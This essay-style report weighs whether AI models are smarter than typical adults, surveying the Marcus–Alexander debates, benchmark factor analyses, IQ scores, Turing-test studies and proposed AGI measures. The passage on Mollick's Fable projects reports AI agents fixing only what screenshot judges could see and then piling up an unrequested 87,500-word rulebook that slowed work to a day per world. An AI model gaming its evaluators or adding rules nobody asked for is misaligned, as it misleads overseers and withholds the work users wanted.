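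AI may have passed the novel-reading task earlier. At the start of 2025, Marcus predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks that year. *2025 in AI predictions*, which scored such forecasts, rated his as correct but noted that AI had perhaps managed the reading task. The film task adds pictures, sound and comic timing, so a model could read well and still fail it.

Whether a model passes the tasks on obituaries, legal briefs and code depends on how strictly the judges read the conditions. One invented case would disqualify a brief, however good the rest was. Hotz's server is evidence that models can build substantial software, but Hotz is an expert and the bet allows for a non-expert customer. "Bug-free" is also a standard that professional programmers rarely meet over 10,000 lines.

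Prize-winning books and screenplays look furthest away. *Hurtling through 2026* considers a much easier task, writing a two-hour visual novel (a kind of interactive story) as good as the trashiest ones that people still buy. It suggests that AI could probably do this from a one-paragraph prompt, given good supporting software.

A generous judge could therefore already pass models on about five tasks (novels, games, code, discovery and formal proofs), while a strict one could still pass them on none. Marcus's count of zero is defensible by the strict standard, but it doesn't show that models are far from passing.

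### Named failures and the next model

The main reply to Marcus comes from Scott Alexander, who described a cycle in *My Bet*, a 2022 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. A company releases an impressive model, and somebody, usually Marcus, shows that it fails at trivial tasks and says the tasks need real intelligence. A bigger model then does them easily, and the critics find slightly harder ones.

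Alexander tested this on Marcus's own examples. GPT-2 had written, for instance, that two trophies and another one made five. Alexander gave a later version of GPT-3 nine of the prompts that GPT-2 had failed, and it got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly he marked. He then tried six prompts that Marcus and a colleague, Ernest Davis, had used against the original GPT-3, and the later version scored 4.5 out of six. One prompt was about getting a wide table through a doorway. The original GPT-3's answer was to saw the door in half, and the later version's was to take the legs off the table. Alexander also tried similar prompts of his own, in case OpenAI had trained the model on Marcus's.

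Alexander accepted that people might well have some kind of intelligence that GPTs lack, and argued only that a failure that disappears in the next model can't be evidence of it. He and Marcus disagreed less about the facts than their readers might have thought. Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis could find plenty of reasoning failures within a day of getting GPT-4, but Alexander declined because he expected the same, as he explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*.

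In *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that people use language mainly to express and perceive intentions, while GPT-3 only extrapolated text. He said this was why nobody used it to answer email or write a legal brief. People now use language models for both, so these examples no longer support the sceptics, whether the models grasp intentions or just extrapolate much better.

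### The bet with Vitor

Alexander did find someone to bet with, a commenter called Vitor. DALL-E 2, an image generator that OpenAI released in 2022, could draw all the items in a prompt but kept attaching them to the wrong things. For example, it put the lipstick meant for the fox on the astronaut. Vitor thought that fixing this would require an actual model of the world, and that the problem might be as hard as AI itself. In June 2022 the two bet $100, on terms that Alexander recounts in Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*.

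They agreed on five prompts. One asked for a stained glass image of a library, where a woman has a raven on her shoulder and the raven holds a key. On 1 June 2025, the best image model would get ten tries at each prompt. Alexander would win if, for three of the five prompts, at least one of the ten images was right in every detail. The writer Gwern would settle disputes.

Three months later Alexander announced that he had already won the bet with Google's Imagen. Professional image raters judged that Imagen had got only one of the five prompts right, so he withdrew the claim. DALL-E 3 got two right in January 2024. On the closing date ChatGPT's 4o model got all five right, each on its first try, and Gwern ruled for Alexander. Vitor conceded but complained that Alexander had adjusted terms and announced victories without consulting him. Alexander apologised in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread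 390*.

The terms were generous to the AI, as Vitor acknowledged in a comment on Marcus's newsletter, Marcus on AI. Suppose a model draws a scene correctly only one time in five. Its chance of at least one correct image in ten is 1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 89%, and it would pass three or more of the five prompts about 99% of the time. Few people would say that a person who followed instructions one time in five had understood them. This didn't decide the bet, because 4o didn't need the extra tries.

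In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted the result but objected that success on five prompts, public for three years, doesn't amount to mastery of compositionality, the ability to build a whole correctly out of its parts. Companies could have trained on those prompts or on close variants. He asked 4o for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels, and it failed four times in a row. He predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

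Alexander answered that 4o also succeeded on new prompts of about the same difficulty, which deals with the worry that it had been trained on the answers. He had already reported that it failed on a harder prompt. He thought the model was like a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once, and that it would improve when it could plan a picture, draw part of it and check the prompt again.

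So the evidence, at least up to mid-2025, supports Alexander on particular failures and Marcus on the broader kind. Larger models could handle harder tasks, but they still failed at some point. Where they fail matters a lot for a comparison with ordinary people. Most adults draw far worse than 4o, but nearly all of them could see from the finished picture that the bear was missing a head. When Marcus asked 4o to find the errors, it misread its own output.

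### What prediction can teach, and what it may not

In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, published on Astral Codex Ten in February 2026, Alexander disputed the premise that predicting text can't produce a model of the world. He argued that sceptics confuse how a system learned with how it works. Evolution selected human brains for survival and reproduction, but someone doing algebra isn't thinking about either. According to the theory of predictive coding, brains also learn by constantly predicting their next sensory input, and they build a model of the world because it improves those predictions.

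His technical example comes from Anthropic researchers who looked inside Claude as it predicted where a line of text would break. They found that it tracks its position in the line with helix-shaped curves in a six-dimensional space, and compares lengths by rotating those curves. Predicting a line break is a next-token task, and the network solves it with something like geometry. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* makes the same point with medical notes. A doctor only has to write down that a patient developed a fever, but a program that predicts the next line of the notes has to work out what the disease will do.

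This is a good answer to Brooks, who denied that such systems could have any model of the world, but a weaker one to Marcus. Training reduces a network's average error, and very rare situations barely affect that average. The network's model of the world can therefore be excellent for common cases and poor for strange ones, which is roughly the pattern Marcus describes.

Alexander has a second argument for people who still think language models are a dead end. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, from May 2026, he assumes for the sake of argument that AGI needs a breakthrough as big as the transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models. He estimates how long that might take using Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted for a given time will probably last about as long again. His numbers fit a simple formula in which, if *a* years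 have passed since the last such breakthrough, the chance of waiting more than *t* further years is *a*/(*a* + *t*). Nine years after the transformer, this gives a 25% chance that the next one comes within three years. For a breakthrough as big as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25% after about five years.

The same formula also gives a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years for an advance as important as the transformer, so it is more a measure of ignorance than a prediction. Alexander thinks the wait will be shorter because the field now has far more researchers, and because companies will quickly try rival ideas if scaling stops working. He may be right, but a one-in-four chance over several years does not support a claim about the *next* model. If Marcus is right that a new approach is necessary, the prediction about the next release still fails.

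Readers of Astral Codex Ten argued over which missing ability would matter most, and several chose continual learning. Companies freeze a model's parameters before they release it, so it doesn't keep learning from its work as a new employee does. One reader thought current models were already more competent than the average human at many office tasks but couldn't learn as they worked. Another blamed economics, since a company that trains a new model every couple of months has little reason to let the old one keep learning.

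### What Marcus makes of Astra

Marcus made his biggest concession in a post on the day Astra launched. He called the model impressive and granted that it builds symbolic world models, which are explicit descriptions of a situation that it can update and reason over. In one ARC-AGI-3 puzzle, it kept compact notes on the current level, the direction a hub was facing and the lengths of the moving parts. Marcus, who had campaigned for symbolic world models for nearly a decade, found this "*extraordinarily* vindicating".

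He has a fair claim to part of the credit. He said that systems would need explicit models of the world, and one of the most capable systems now works better by writing one down. But in 2023 he also said that this would take new architectures with world models at their core, and OpenAI has not explained how Astra works, as he himself complains. If a language model learned through training to keep such notes as text, Alexander can claim the result too, since he thinks prediction and scale lead to world models without anybody building them in.

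Marcus says the key question is how robust the ability is, and that nobody outside OpenAI knows. It is easier to build a model of a puzzle with fixed rules and a clear win condition than of a family argument or a half-finished house renovation, where nobody supplies a list of the relevant parts. Most adults cope with such situations reasonably well. Marcus called his verdict very tentative and noted that enthusiasts got early access to Astra while sceptics did not. By 13 November, in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) was writing mostly about high costs, falling prices and studies that found poor returns. These financial complaints bear only indirectly on the prediction, because a model can lose money for its maker and still outperform most of its users.

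### Pure language models and the products on sale

Whether Astra refutes the sceptics depends on what they doubt. In February 2025, after the previous year's slowdown, Marcus (2025) claimed in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* that "pure scaling" had failed to produce AGI. He appears to have written a comment on Astral Codex Ten that describes his main claim of 2022 in similar terms: more training data alone would not solve the problems of hallucinations and reasoning.

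Read that way, the claim has held up well, because companies did not rely on more data alone. They also trained models on problems with checkable answers, let them reason at length, and gave them tools. Scores can also depend heavily on the harness, the software around a model during a test. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 63% in the ordinary set-up and 99% with a different harness. In Antithesis' 2026 interview *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*, Marcus argued that AI companies had quietly adopted symbolic methods, for instance in Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, while maintaining in public that scaling would be enough.

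Benjamin Todd (2025) replied in *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* that reasoning models are still basically language models with a lot of extra reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards good answers. Both descriptions are accurate, since these products are built around a language model but none on sale is a pure text predictor. The narrow claim about pure text predictors therefore does little to rebut Altman, whose Berlin audience was comparing itself with whatever OpenAI would sell as GPT-5, including any additions to the language model.

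Sceptics who make the narrow claim also risk making it untestable. If they credit every success to the additions and blame every failure on the language model underneath, no result can count against them. Marcus has avoided this problem where he set dates. His bet with Brundage covers AI systems of any design, and he has said that such failures of compositionality should still be easy to find at the end of 2027. If they are hard to find by then, he will have been wrong about the products as well.

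## The case that models and people cannot be ranked on one scale

On a third view, whether a model is smarter than the typical adult depends on which abilities one counts, because models are far ahead of most people on some and behind on others. Supporters and sceptics both assume that the question has a single answer and that better evidence will settle it. Models also overtake people on different abilities at different times, so no release will make the prediction true all at once.

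### Why one number works tolerably well for people

Charles Spearman proposed the general factor, *g*, in 1904 to explain why people's test scores were correlated, and later researchers found the same pattern across many tests, populations and cultures. The factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026). Psychologists still dispute whether *g* is one capacity in the brain or a by-product of tests that draw on overlapping skills. Either way, a total score is informative because a person's result on one test gives a fair idea of how they would do on another.

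The invented scores below, out of 100, show how this works for four people and fails for a model with an uneven profile.

| | Vocabulary | Number puzzles | Picture puzzles | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40 | 45 | 35 | 40 |
| Ben | 50 | 40 | 55 | 48 |
| Chloe | 60 | 65 | 50 | 58 |
| Dev | 70 | 70 | 80 | 73 |
| Model | 98 | 97 | 25 | 73 |

A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. Among the four people, vocabulary correlates at 0.88 with number puzzles and 0.90 with picture puzzles, and the two kinds of puzzle correlate at 0.64 with each other. The average is a reasonable summary of who is good at these tests, although it hides a few details, such as Ben's small lead over Chloe on pictures.

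Adding the model as a fifth test taker changes the correlation between vocabulary and picture puzzles from 0.90 to −0.20, and between number and picture puzzles from 0.64 to −0.25. The model has the same average as Dev, but Dev does well on all three tests, while the model does worse than all four people on picture puzzles. If the other two tests are weighted equally, Dev ranks higher when picture puzzles count for more than a third of the total, and the model does when they count for less.

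This doesn't make every ranking arbitrary. Ben beats the model only if pictures count for more than about 64% of the total, and few people would weight them that heavily. The third view is therefore strongest when a model's weaknesses are many or important, and weaker when they are a few oddities.

### The general factor among models

Krakauer, of the Santa Fe Institute, tested whether language models have a general factor of their own. He treated 39 models as the test takers and 14 benchmarks as the tests. The models were released between February 2019, when GPT-2 came out, and late 2025, and came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral. He took the scores mostly from the companies' own reports. Only 42% of the model and benchmark pairs had a score, because companies stop reporting old tests and early models were never tested on the new ones.

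His main analysis therefore used the 19 models with scores on all five benchmarks: MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), GSM8K (school arithmetic in words), MATH (competition problems), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science). He put the five sets of scores on a common scale and applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the tests that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. With *K* tests, that sum captures a share of λ₁/*K*, where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of the table of correlations between tests. Here λ₁ was 4.50, so the sum captured 4.50/5, or 90%, of the variation. The same calculation for the four invented people gives 87%.

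Much of that 90% arises because later models are better at nearly everything. A mix of old and new models will therefore show strong correlations even if models released at the same time have quite different strengths. To account for this, Krakauer subtracted the average improvement over time from each benchmark, and also analysed models from each period separately. The table gives the share of variation that one factor explained, with the number of models in brackets. The four-test version leaves out GPQA Diamond.

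| Models included | Four tests | Five tests |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 79% (3) | – |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 92% (8) | 92% (7) |
| April to September 2024 | 80% (7) | 77% (7) |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 64% (4) | – |
| All periods | 93% (22) | 90% (19) |
| All periods, time trend removed | 81% (22) | 77% (19) |

Krakauer thinks the factor was strongest when every company improved its models in the same way, with bigger networks and more data. He says it weakened as companies began to specialise in code, long reasoning and tool use. The newest models seemed to differ along a second dimension, with some better at searching for a solution and others better at recalling facts. He concludes that AI is not converging on one general ability, and would rather describe how many dimensions its abilities have. He also doubts that it makes much sense to test a model without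 its tools, and compares this to testing a literate person who is not allowed to write anything down.

The evidence for the rise and fall is weak. The rise starts from three models and the last step of the fall is based on four, which Krakauer acknowledges is too few for a significance test. When he compared his results with 10,000 random shufflings of the scores, the first factor was significant in every analysis he could test and the second in none. Saturation could explain part of the drop from 92% to 77%, which compares two groups of seven models. Average scores rose from 59% to 80% between those periods, and when most models score near the top of a test, small accidental differences determine their order.

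He also found that the correlations between the five tests averaged −0.24 after he removed the general factor, which he interpreted as a sign of trade-offs, for example between knowledge and code. But the five tests have almost equal weights in the factor, so each model's remaining scores must add up to about zero. If those remaining scores vary by similar amounts on each test, this alone produces an average correlation of −0.25.

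Larger samples also show a strong general factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor explains 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Ilić and Gignac found about 66% across 591 models in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023). They preferred to call the factor achievement, meaning what the models had learned, rather than intelligence. The result depends on the choice of models and tests, though. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an analysis of 29 models that found three factors, the largest of which explained only 33% of the variation the tests shared.

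The general factor among models, at 66–77%, is stronger than the one among people. This doesn't rule out the third view, because these studies compare models only with other models. Suppose one older model had scored 70, 68 and 10 on the three invented tests, and another had scored 85, 83 and 18. Scores on the tests would correlate almost perfectly across these two models and the one in the table, yet all three would be worse than Ana at picture puzzles. One scale can fit models and another can fit people without any single scale fitting both.

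Even among models, a single score hides some reversals in rank. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks, gives GPT-6 Astra 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 164, but Fable leads by 167 to 164 on software engineering alone (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). In the October index from Artificial Analysis (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 leads Astra by 58 to 57. That index weights knowledge work, coding, science and general questions equally, and different weights could easily reverse such a small lead.

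### IQ scores for language models

IQ tests seem to put models and people on the same scale. In July 2026 several versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 136 on an offline test run by the site Tracking AI, six points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026). That score would put a person in the top 1%. Tracking AI also gives models a public test from the Norwegian branch of Mensa, but it keeps the offline test unpublished so that models cannot train on the answers.

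The unpublished set is a sensible precaution. CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* reported that in April 2025 o3 scored 136 on the public test and 116 on the offline one. By July 2026 models had passed 140 on the public test, but none before GPT-5.6 had scored above 130 offline, according to 新智元's *GPT-5.6智商首破130天才线！比99%人类聪明* (2026). Training on the public questions, or on discussions of them, would produce such a gap, although the offline puzzles may also just be harder for models. A headline that gives an IQ without naming the test could be off by 20 points because of this gap alone.

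Even when the questions are secret, the norms remain a problem. The tester converts the number of correct answers into a rank among people, on a scale where the average is 100 and the standard deviation is 15. GPT-5.6's score of 136 therefore means that it solved as many puzzles as roughly the top 1% of people would. This shows that the model is good at the puzzles, but it is smarter than 99% of people only if it also has the other abilities that usually go with a high score in people.

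The Mensa test also has only one type of question, in which the test taker works out the missing piece of a pattern. A proper IQ test for adults would also cover vocabulary, arithmetic, short-term memory and speed. A person's score on pattern puzzles predicts those other abilities fairly well, but we can't infer much from a model's score about untested abilities, such as following a conversation between five people.

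A model's score can also depend on whether it gets the puzzles as pictures or as text. GPT-4 often misread the pictures, so *AIs ranked by IQ* described all 35 puzzles in words, in enough detail for a reader to draw them. GPT-4 then averaged 13 correct answers over two attempts in March 2024, for an estimated IQ of 85. A person taking the test has to interpret the pictures as well as reason about them, while a model given the text only has to reason. In June 2025 the ten highest-scoring models all took the test as text, according to Voronoi's *Comparing the IQ of AI Models* (2025). The difference between formats has since disappeared at the top, as the version of GPT-5.6 that works from pictures also scored 136. Research on other IQ tests, reported by PsyPost, also found that models' results varied widely with the format of the questions.

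The site AI IQ converts 12 benchmarks into IQ scores for abstract, mathematical, programming and academic reasoning, then takes a plain average of the four, according to VentureBeat's *AI IQ is here*. This is better than relying on one kind of puzzle, but all four areas resemble exams. The site doesn't score practical judgement or the ability to deal with people, so a weakness in either can't lower the result.

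### Mollick's "jagged AGI"

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, accepts that models are uneven but still thinks the word AGI is useful. He co-wrote a 2023 paper about a "jagged technological frontier", in which AI does some tasks easily and fails at others that seem about as hard. The researcher Andrej Karpathy popularised "jagged intelligence" the next year, and probably took the adjective from that paper, according to *Phrase*, a post to a linguists' mailing list (O'Toole, 2026). In April 2025 Mollick suggested calling o3 and Gemini 2.5 "Jagged AGI" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He meant that they were superhuman in enough areas to change how people work, but so unreliable that it often took an expert to know where to trust them.

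Nineteen months later, Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defined AGI as an AI "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that people can do with a computer. This definition compares AI with experts rather than with the typical adult. It leaves out physical work, dealing with other people, and most jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many. Mollick judged that Claude Fable 5.2, which he had used before its release, "almost" met this definition.

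The biggest change since 2025 is in the kind of failure he describes. He now says that jaggedness "is no longer about simple errors or hallucinations", which makes it harder to explain. For example, he asked Fable to recreate a notoriously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, and to make it fun. He found no major errors in the result, but the first version was a joyless fifteen-week course website with tests, and the next was a children's game about ringing bells. Fable fixed each problem within minutes, but only after he pointed it out.

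In a larger project, Mollick had Fable direct teams of AI agents to build 3D worlds, and they made 328 in two days, according to 新智元's *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026). The quality varied, and three teams separately made a cyclone of animals. Mollick told Fable to stop building new worlds and polish the existing ones. The agents then required each new version to beat the old one in a vote by AI judges, based on 12 screenshots. Teams began fixing only what the screenshots showed, so the lead agent banned that, and the rules multiplied. After 12 days the agents had a rulebook of 204 sections and about 87,500 words that Mollick had never asked for, and getting one world through the checks took about a day.

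Almost every project had AI critics or judges, but they only found faults and added fixes. None checked whether the work had become too long, repetitive or dull. Fable also kept adding and never cut when Mollick had it write a research paper. He thinks that knowing when one's own work isn't good enough is a large part of being an expert, and that AI is now most jagged in this skill.

Mollick's examples fit the third view well, because a model that can build hundreds of worlds still failed to notice something most adults would see quickly. They are less useful as a measurement, since he was judging somebody else's work, which is easier than judging one's own, and had no group of ordinary people attempting the same projects. He also concedes that his vague instruction to polish the worlds started the problem, and that human organisations hamper themselves with rules too. One person's experience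 with one model can't establish that simple errors have disappeared.

### When the weakest ability passes the typical person

Mollick doesn't expect this state of affairs to be permanent, and wonders, "a bit anxiously, how long it will last" (quoted by Downes, 2026, in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*). His question leads to the best reply to the third view. If a model is better than the typical person at everything, even what it does worst, it ranks higher under any weights, however uneven its abilities are. In the invented table, Dev beats Ana on all three tests, so Dev ranks higher no matter how much pictures count.

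Morris, Dan Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind put numbers on this idea in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (2026). They measure progress towards AGI by a system's weakest ability. For each task, they subtract the human average from the model's score and divide by the human standard deviation. On AIME, a mathematics contest for strong school students, the human average is 6.24 and the standard deviation is 3.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, which is 1.99 standard deviations above the average. On the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, it scored 1.02 standard deviations below the human average.

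Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 above the human average in mathematics and 0.47 above it on the puzzles, so the weaker ability passed that average within one generation. Something similar happened on ARC-AGI-3, where OpenAI reports 99.9% for Astra, although scores on that test depend heavily on the harness. Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to last, but they acknowledge that it may be only a phase and that a sufficiently advanced system could teach itself whatever it lacked.

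The reply works only if someone has measured the weakest ability, which is much harder than measuring an average. Both sides must agree on the list of abilities in advance, because a supporter could otherwise raise the minimum by leaving out the worst one. Each ability needs a baseline from ordinary adults. The AIME figures don't provide one, since the people who enter that contest are far better at mathematics than the median adult. The same model also has to pass every test in the same set-up, without a special harness for each.

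Uncertainty also compounds across abilities. If testers are 98% sure that a model outperforms the typical person on each of 50 abilities, and their errors are independent, they can be only about 36% sure that it does so on all 50.

However, this standard is stricter than the one people apply to each other. Morris and colleagues point out that nobody is equally good at everything. If ten abilities were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. Real abilities correlate, so the true share is higher, but plenty of people widely considered clever are below average at something, such as finding their way around a strange town. A model that passes the typical person on every ability would certainly be smarter, but one that falls short on a few might still count as smarter, depending on how the abilities are combined. Nobody has yet published a profile complete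 enough to apply either standard. The example profile from Morris and colleagues has five tasks, and only two of them use real data.

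## What evidence would count as conclusive

A test could settle whether a model is smarter than most people if its designers decided, before anyone saw the results, which people the model has to beat, which abilities count, how to combine the separate results, and what result would show the claim is false. Most proposed tests leave at least one of these unspecified.

### The Turing test

Alan Turing proposed the best-known test in 1950. An interrogator exchanges text messages with a person and a machine, and both try to convince the interrogator that they are the human. The machine passes if interrogators cannot reliably tell which is which.

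*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported the first machine to pass this three-way version. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays research participants. Each interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system on a split screen for up to five minutes, then said which one was human. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages.

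They tested GPT-4.5 with two sets of instructions. The first told it to convince the interrogator that it was human, and included some background such as recent news. The second also told it to play an introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, mostly answers in fewer than five words, never ends a sentence with a full stop and doesn't know much about the world. Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 over the real person as the human in 73% of games when it played this character, and in 36% when it didn't.

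If the interrogators had been guessing, any machine would have won about half its games. To rule this out, Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. It won 23% of its games, so interrogators could tell people from a weak machine.

The result didn't end the dispute, mainly because the same model both passed and failed. A few lines about slang and punctuation doubled GPT-4.5's score, though nobody thinks they doubled its intelligence, so failing the test is poor evidence that a model is less intelligent than people. Jones and Bergen reply that style alone can't explain a pass, since the machine has to seem more human than the real person it competes with. This probably does take a lot of conversational skill, but they also accept that the test measures how humanlike a machine is, not how intelligent.

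The interrogators' choices support this. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Some of their most accurate verdicts came when they picked the witness who didn't know something as the human. A machine that knew far more than its human rival would have to hide this to win, so the Turing test penalises the superiority that Altman and others predict.

The pass mark is also debatable. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which each participant talked to only one partner and judged whether it was human. Participants judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and real people 67% of the time. GPT-4 passed if the standard is the 50% expected from guessing, but failed if it had to be judged human as often as real people were.

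### Ten abilities and one score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the breadth and the level of its mental abilities. Its list of abilities comes from research on human intelligence. Gary Marcus, a leading sceptic, is one of the paper's 33 authors.

The list comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over more than a century by studying how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. The theory places a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and narrow ones such as induction at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities, scored each out of ten, and count a total of 100 as AGI.

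| Ability | Examples of what it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, geometry, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, planning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Keeping text, sounds and images in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning from new experiences | 0 | 0 |
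| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling things without inventing them | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and producing images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, calculating, reacting | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Khoja, another of the authors, explained where GPT-5 lost its points in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025). GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage because it retained nothing it learned from one session to the next. A long prompt can disguise this for a while, but not for weeks or months. It lost points on retrieval because it invented answers to more than 30% of the questions on one test of obscure facts. It lost reasoning points mostly on visual puzzles, and Khoja and Hiscott suspected that it had misread the pictures, since models did much better on the same kind of puzzle in words.

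GPT-5 scored low for speed, even though it reads, writes and calculates much faster than people, because it was slower at some tasks that involve sounds, pictures or operating a computer. A large lead on one task can't make up for a deficit on another. Because of the ten-point limit, a total of 100 shows that a system has matched an educated adult, but not how far ahead it is. The total is therefore of limited use for deciding whether a model is *clearly* smarter.

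A well-educated adult is also a higher standard than a typical one. The sample questions include the molecular geometry of sulfur tetrafluoride, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the use of contrapposto (a standing pose with the weight on one leg) in ancient sculpture. Most adults would get at least one of these wrong, so the typical person would probably score below 100. A model could surpass most people before it reached 100, and GPT-5's score of 57 does not mean that it had 57% of a typical person's ability.

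Nobody seems to have published a full set of scores for a 2026 model. In August 2026 the definition's official page, by Hendrycks and colleagues, still gave only the results for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The Center for AI Safety, where Hendrycks works, launched a dashboard in 2025 that tracks the industry's progress by this definition, but the launch announcement gave no score for any model newer than GPT-5.

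At least one of the gaps has probably narrowed. The version of GPT-5.6 that works from pictures did as well on an IQ test as the one that works from text, so the best models may now lose few reasoning points by misreading pictures. Their score on memory storage is harder to guess, because many products now save notes between sessions and the score would depend on whether the testers counted this as memory.

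### What one zero does to an average

A system with perfect scores on nine abilities and zero on memory storage would get 90 out of 100. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) objects that such a system would not be generally intelligent, because people's abilities depend on each other. For example, reasoning needs working memory, and learning needs a place to store what has been learned. Fourati therefore wants a score that falls sharply when any ability is very weak.

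The usual average is one member of a family called generalised means. For scores *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s*<sub>*n*</sub>, the mean with exponent *p* is

*M*<sub>*p*</sub> = [(*s*<sub>1</sub><sup>*p*</sup> + *s*<sub>2</sub><sup>*p*</sup> + … + *s*<sub>*n*</sub><sup>*p*</sup>) / *n*]<sup>1/*p*</sup>

When *p* is 1, this is the arithmetic mean, or ordinary average. Low scores count for more as *p* falls, and when *p* is a very large negative number the result is practically the lowest score. The formula doesn't work at *p* = 0, but the values on either side of it approach the geometric mean, which is

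*M*<sub>0</sub> = (*s*<sub>1</sub> × *s*<sub>2</sub> × … × *s*<sub>*n*</sub>)<sup>1/*n*</sup>

GPT-5's ten scores are 90%, 100%, 100%, 70%, 40%, 0%, 40%, 40%, 60% and 30%. Their arithmetic mean is 57%. Their geometric mean is zero, because it is calculated from the product of the scores and one score is zero.

Fourati avoids this by replacing a zero with a tiny positive number. The choice of number has an enormous effect on the geometric mean and almost none on the arithmetic mean:

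| Score used for memory storage | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 57% | 0% |
| 0.0001% | 57% | 15% |
| 1% | 57% | 39% |
| 10% | 58% | 49% |
| 30% | 60% | 54% |

Fourati reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, using a slightly earlier set of scores that averaged 58%. The 16% mostly reflects the tiny number used in place of GPT-5's zero for memory storage. No memory test could distinguish a score of 0.0001% from one of 1%, but using 1% instead of 0.0001% raises the geometric mean from 15% to 39%. Without memory storage, the other nine abilities have an arithmetic mean of 63% and a geometric mean of 58%, so their unevenness lowers the result by only about five points.

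Fourati's preferred measure averages *M*<sub>*p*</sub> over all values of *p* from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-5 24% and GPT-4 7%. Fourati defends the measure by pointing out that 24% is closer than 58% to the 10% to 18% that versions of GPT-5 scored on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. This is weak support, because a percentage of puzzles solved and an average over exponents measure different things.

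The objection to the ordinary average is still a good one, since 90 would be a misleading score for a system that couldn't learn anything new. But a score near zero can also mislead. Some people with severe amnesia cannot form new memories but score normally on IQ tests. They need a lot of help in daily life, as Fourati would expect, but few would say they have almost no intelligence. Publishing the average and the lowest score side by side would be clearer than blending them into one number.

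### Ranking a system among real adults

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) presents a Google DeepMind framework that puts more emphasis on measuring people. It criticizes earlier proposals, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, for lacking solid comparisons with human performance and covering too little of human thinking.

The framework has ten faculties, eight of which are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Metacognition means knowing how well one's own thinking is going, and executive functions include planning and resisting impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, require several basic faculties at once.

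Testers would first give the system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be secret, so that no company can train on them, and an independent organisation should check the tasks and the results. A large sample of people would then do the same tasks with the same instructions and access to tools. Finally, the testers would work out what percentage of the people the system outperforms on each faculty.

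The sample would be representative of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Such adults are much closer to the typical person than a "well-educated adult" is, though their median would still be a little above that of all adults.

Burnell and colleagues describe three possible profiles:

- A system below the median on one or more faculties would probably struggle with some things that most people can do.
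- A system above the median on all ten would probably do well in many real situations.
- A system at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample.

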